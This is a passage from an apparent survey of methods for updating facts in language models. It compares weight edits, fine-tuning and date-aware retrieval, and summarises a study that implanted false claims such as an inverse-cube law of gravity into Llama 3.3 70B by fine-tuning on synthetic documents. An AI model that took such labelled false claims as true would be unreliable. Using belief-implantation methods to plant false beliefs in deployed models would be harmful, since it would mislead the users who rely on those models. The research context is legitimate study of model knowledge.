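$$\gamma \;>\; -\langle \nabla m, \Delta \rangle + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the direct effect of the later update on the lead. The second depends on $\kappa$, a limit on how sharply the lead curves as the weights move. Nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance, so CoRSA increases $\gamma$ by training the model to prefer the new answer to the old one, and reduces $\kappa$ by looking for weights where small disturbances do little harm.

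The table shows results for Llama-3.1 after successive updates from AToKe, the chains of dated facts described earlier. F-Learning first trains the model to forget the old answer and then teaches it the new one.

| Method | New answers learned | Other stored facts forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 97.5% | 55.3% |
| MEMIT | 89.3% | 61.4% |
| F-Learning | 95.1% | 46.1% |
| CoRSA | 98.0% | 27.5% |

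CoRSA causes half as much forgetting as ordinary LoRA, and it reduced the rate at which models returned old answers to 4% for Llama-3.1 and 8% for Qwen3. But Nguyen and colleagues count every old answer as a failure. That is right when an edit corrects an error, but when a fact has changed, suppressing the old answer may make it harder for the model to answer questions about the past. A possible remedy would be to put a date in every training pair and prefer the old answer when the date is before the change.

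### Plausible and implausible facts

If models learned changes more readily than contradictions of settled knowledge, mutable facts would take less training to update. In the closest test of this, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the claims into four groups by expected difficulty.

| Group | Example of an implanted claim |
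|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each claim, another model generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. The researchers fine-tuned the model being studied on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested whether it used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether probes could distinguish the claim from true statements.

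Most claims passed the first two tests, but the egregious ones were fragile. For example, the model trained on the cubic law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Results from probes trained to detect falsehoods followed a similar order. In a smaller model with 20 false claims, the probes missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it, but caught most of the rest. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, although a weight edit is badly suited to claims that need several paragraphs to explain.

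The probability the model assigned to a false claim before training explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of success, a much stronger link than Ge and colleagues found for weight edits.

Claims that could have become true since the cutoff were easier to implant, but the results do not separate mutability from other causes. Many of the after-cutoff claims denied surprising events that had really happened, so they were already plausible to the model before it was trained on them. Some of the egregious claims concern scientific laws, which the training text supports far more extensively than a novelist's birthplace. Claims about whether a golfer rejected an offer in 2022 were also fairly easy to implant, even though that fact can no longer change. Correcting an obscure person's birthplace might therefore be as easy as updating their employer, because few other facts would contradict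 the correction.

After training on so many documents about one fact, models tended to bring up the implanted subject in answers to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this tendency by adding the web pages and by starting each document with a special tag that ordinary prompts lack, but they did not eliminate it.

### Why retrieval needs dates

Models usually follow the text in their prompt, but a search can return several answers. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts label any disagreement among the search results for 458 questions. In 62 cases, some sources were out of date. Pages on how many countries recognise same-sex marriage, for example, gave 35, 37 and 38. In another 115 cases the sources disagreed over opinions or research findings, and in five a source was simply wrong.

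Their categories of outdated information and misinformation correspond to change and correction. In both cases the system should give one answer, but it needs different grounds for choosing that answer. The latest source is usually the best guide to a count that keeps growing. It is no better than an older source on where a novelist was born, and it may have copied an error from an earlier page.

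The researchers gave the models each page's publication date where they could find one. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to 74% of the questions with outdated or false sources. When the prompt also stated what kind of disagreement to expect, the figure rose to 80%, a difference of about four questions. For conflicting opinions, the same hint raised it from 36% to 88%. Models thus seem to need little instruction on how to handle outdated sources, and many of the remaining errors came from hedging between answers when one was clearly current.

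Cattan and colleagues say that a model should give priority to up-to-date information, but this suits only questions about the present. For a question about 2022, a page from 2022 may be better than one from today. The system therefore has to compare the date of each fact with the date in the question. Chronos does this when it ranks stored facts:

$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{similarity} + 0.25 \times e^{-\Delta/180}$$

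Here $\Delta$ is the number of days between the date of the fact and the period asked about. This rule can favour the wrong record because it stores only the date a fact began. If the question is who was the richest person on 20 August 2025, the right record is Musk's, which began 438 days earlier, so its date term is $e^{-438/180} \approx 0.09$. Larry Ellison's record gets 0.89, even though he did not take the title until 21 days after the date in question.

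Chronos can still answer correctly if it retrieves both records, because it puts them in order and the model can pick the last one before the date in the question. Storing an end date would be safer, because any record whose period includes that date would get $\Delta = 0$, whether the period began last week or 20 years ago. Without end dates, a single time scale of 180 days penalises durable facts the most, although their age is no reason to doubt them.

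### Choosing a route for three facts

The costs and risks differ enough that no single method suits every fact.

| Route | Cost of one update | Earlier answers | Risk to stable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | A short computation | Usually lost; dated edits keep some | Severe after a few hundred edits |
| Fine-tuning on written documents | Thousands of documents and a training run | Kept best if the text has dates and includes older material | Moderate; mixing in older text reduces it |
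| Retrieval with dates | One record, plus a search for each question | Kept if the old record stays in the store | None to the weights, but a wrong match can displace a right answer |

The first case is the novelist whose birthplace a biographer has corrected from Lyon to Geneva. Lyon was never the right answer, so there is no history to keep. A retrieval record takes little work to add and takes effect at once, but it must be marked as a correction and rank above pages that still say "Lyon", however recent they are. A single weight edit is also quick, though the model may go on describing her as born in France. Fine-tuning is more likely to change such related answers, but Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate the documents for one fact, or $16 with a cheaper model, before the cost of training. That is hard to justify for one little-known person. It makes more sense to add the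 record now and correct the documents that go into the next scheduled training run. The developer has to do this only once, since the answer will not change again.

Suppose the novelist leaves one university for another. The developer should add an end date to the old employer's record and create a new record with a start date, so that questions about last year can still be answered. A replacement edit would risk losing the old answer, and even the best dated weight edits fail too often to rely on. If many people ask about the novelist, it can make sense to include the change in a larger round of training on dated text. If such jobs last five years on average, the constant-rate formula gives an 18% chance that the new answer will be out of date within a year. For facts expected to change much sooner, the developer can skip training and rely on retrieval.

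A figure that changes daily, such as an exchange rate, does not belong in the weights. Generating 40,000 new documents every day at $80 a batch would cost about $29,000 a year, and each answer would be out of date the next morning. Even if 2,000 documents were enough, updating one number would cost about $1,500 a year. Daily weight edits would be cheaper, but in WikiBigEdit a few hundred edits were enough to break a model, fewer than a year of daily updates would need. *Carpe Diem* also found that models whose training continues on new text have particular trouble updating numbers and dates, because the training signal is too weak to displace the old value.

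The system should look up the exchange rate each time, and a classifier such as EG-E5 could help decide which questions need a search. The weights need to supply only stable facts, such as what an exchange rate is and which institution publishes it. If users also ask about past rates, the system must store a new dated value every day instead of overwriting yesterday's. When a search fails, it can give the last stored rate with its date, since that rate is still correct for that day.
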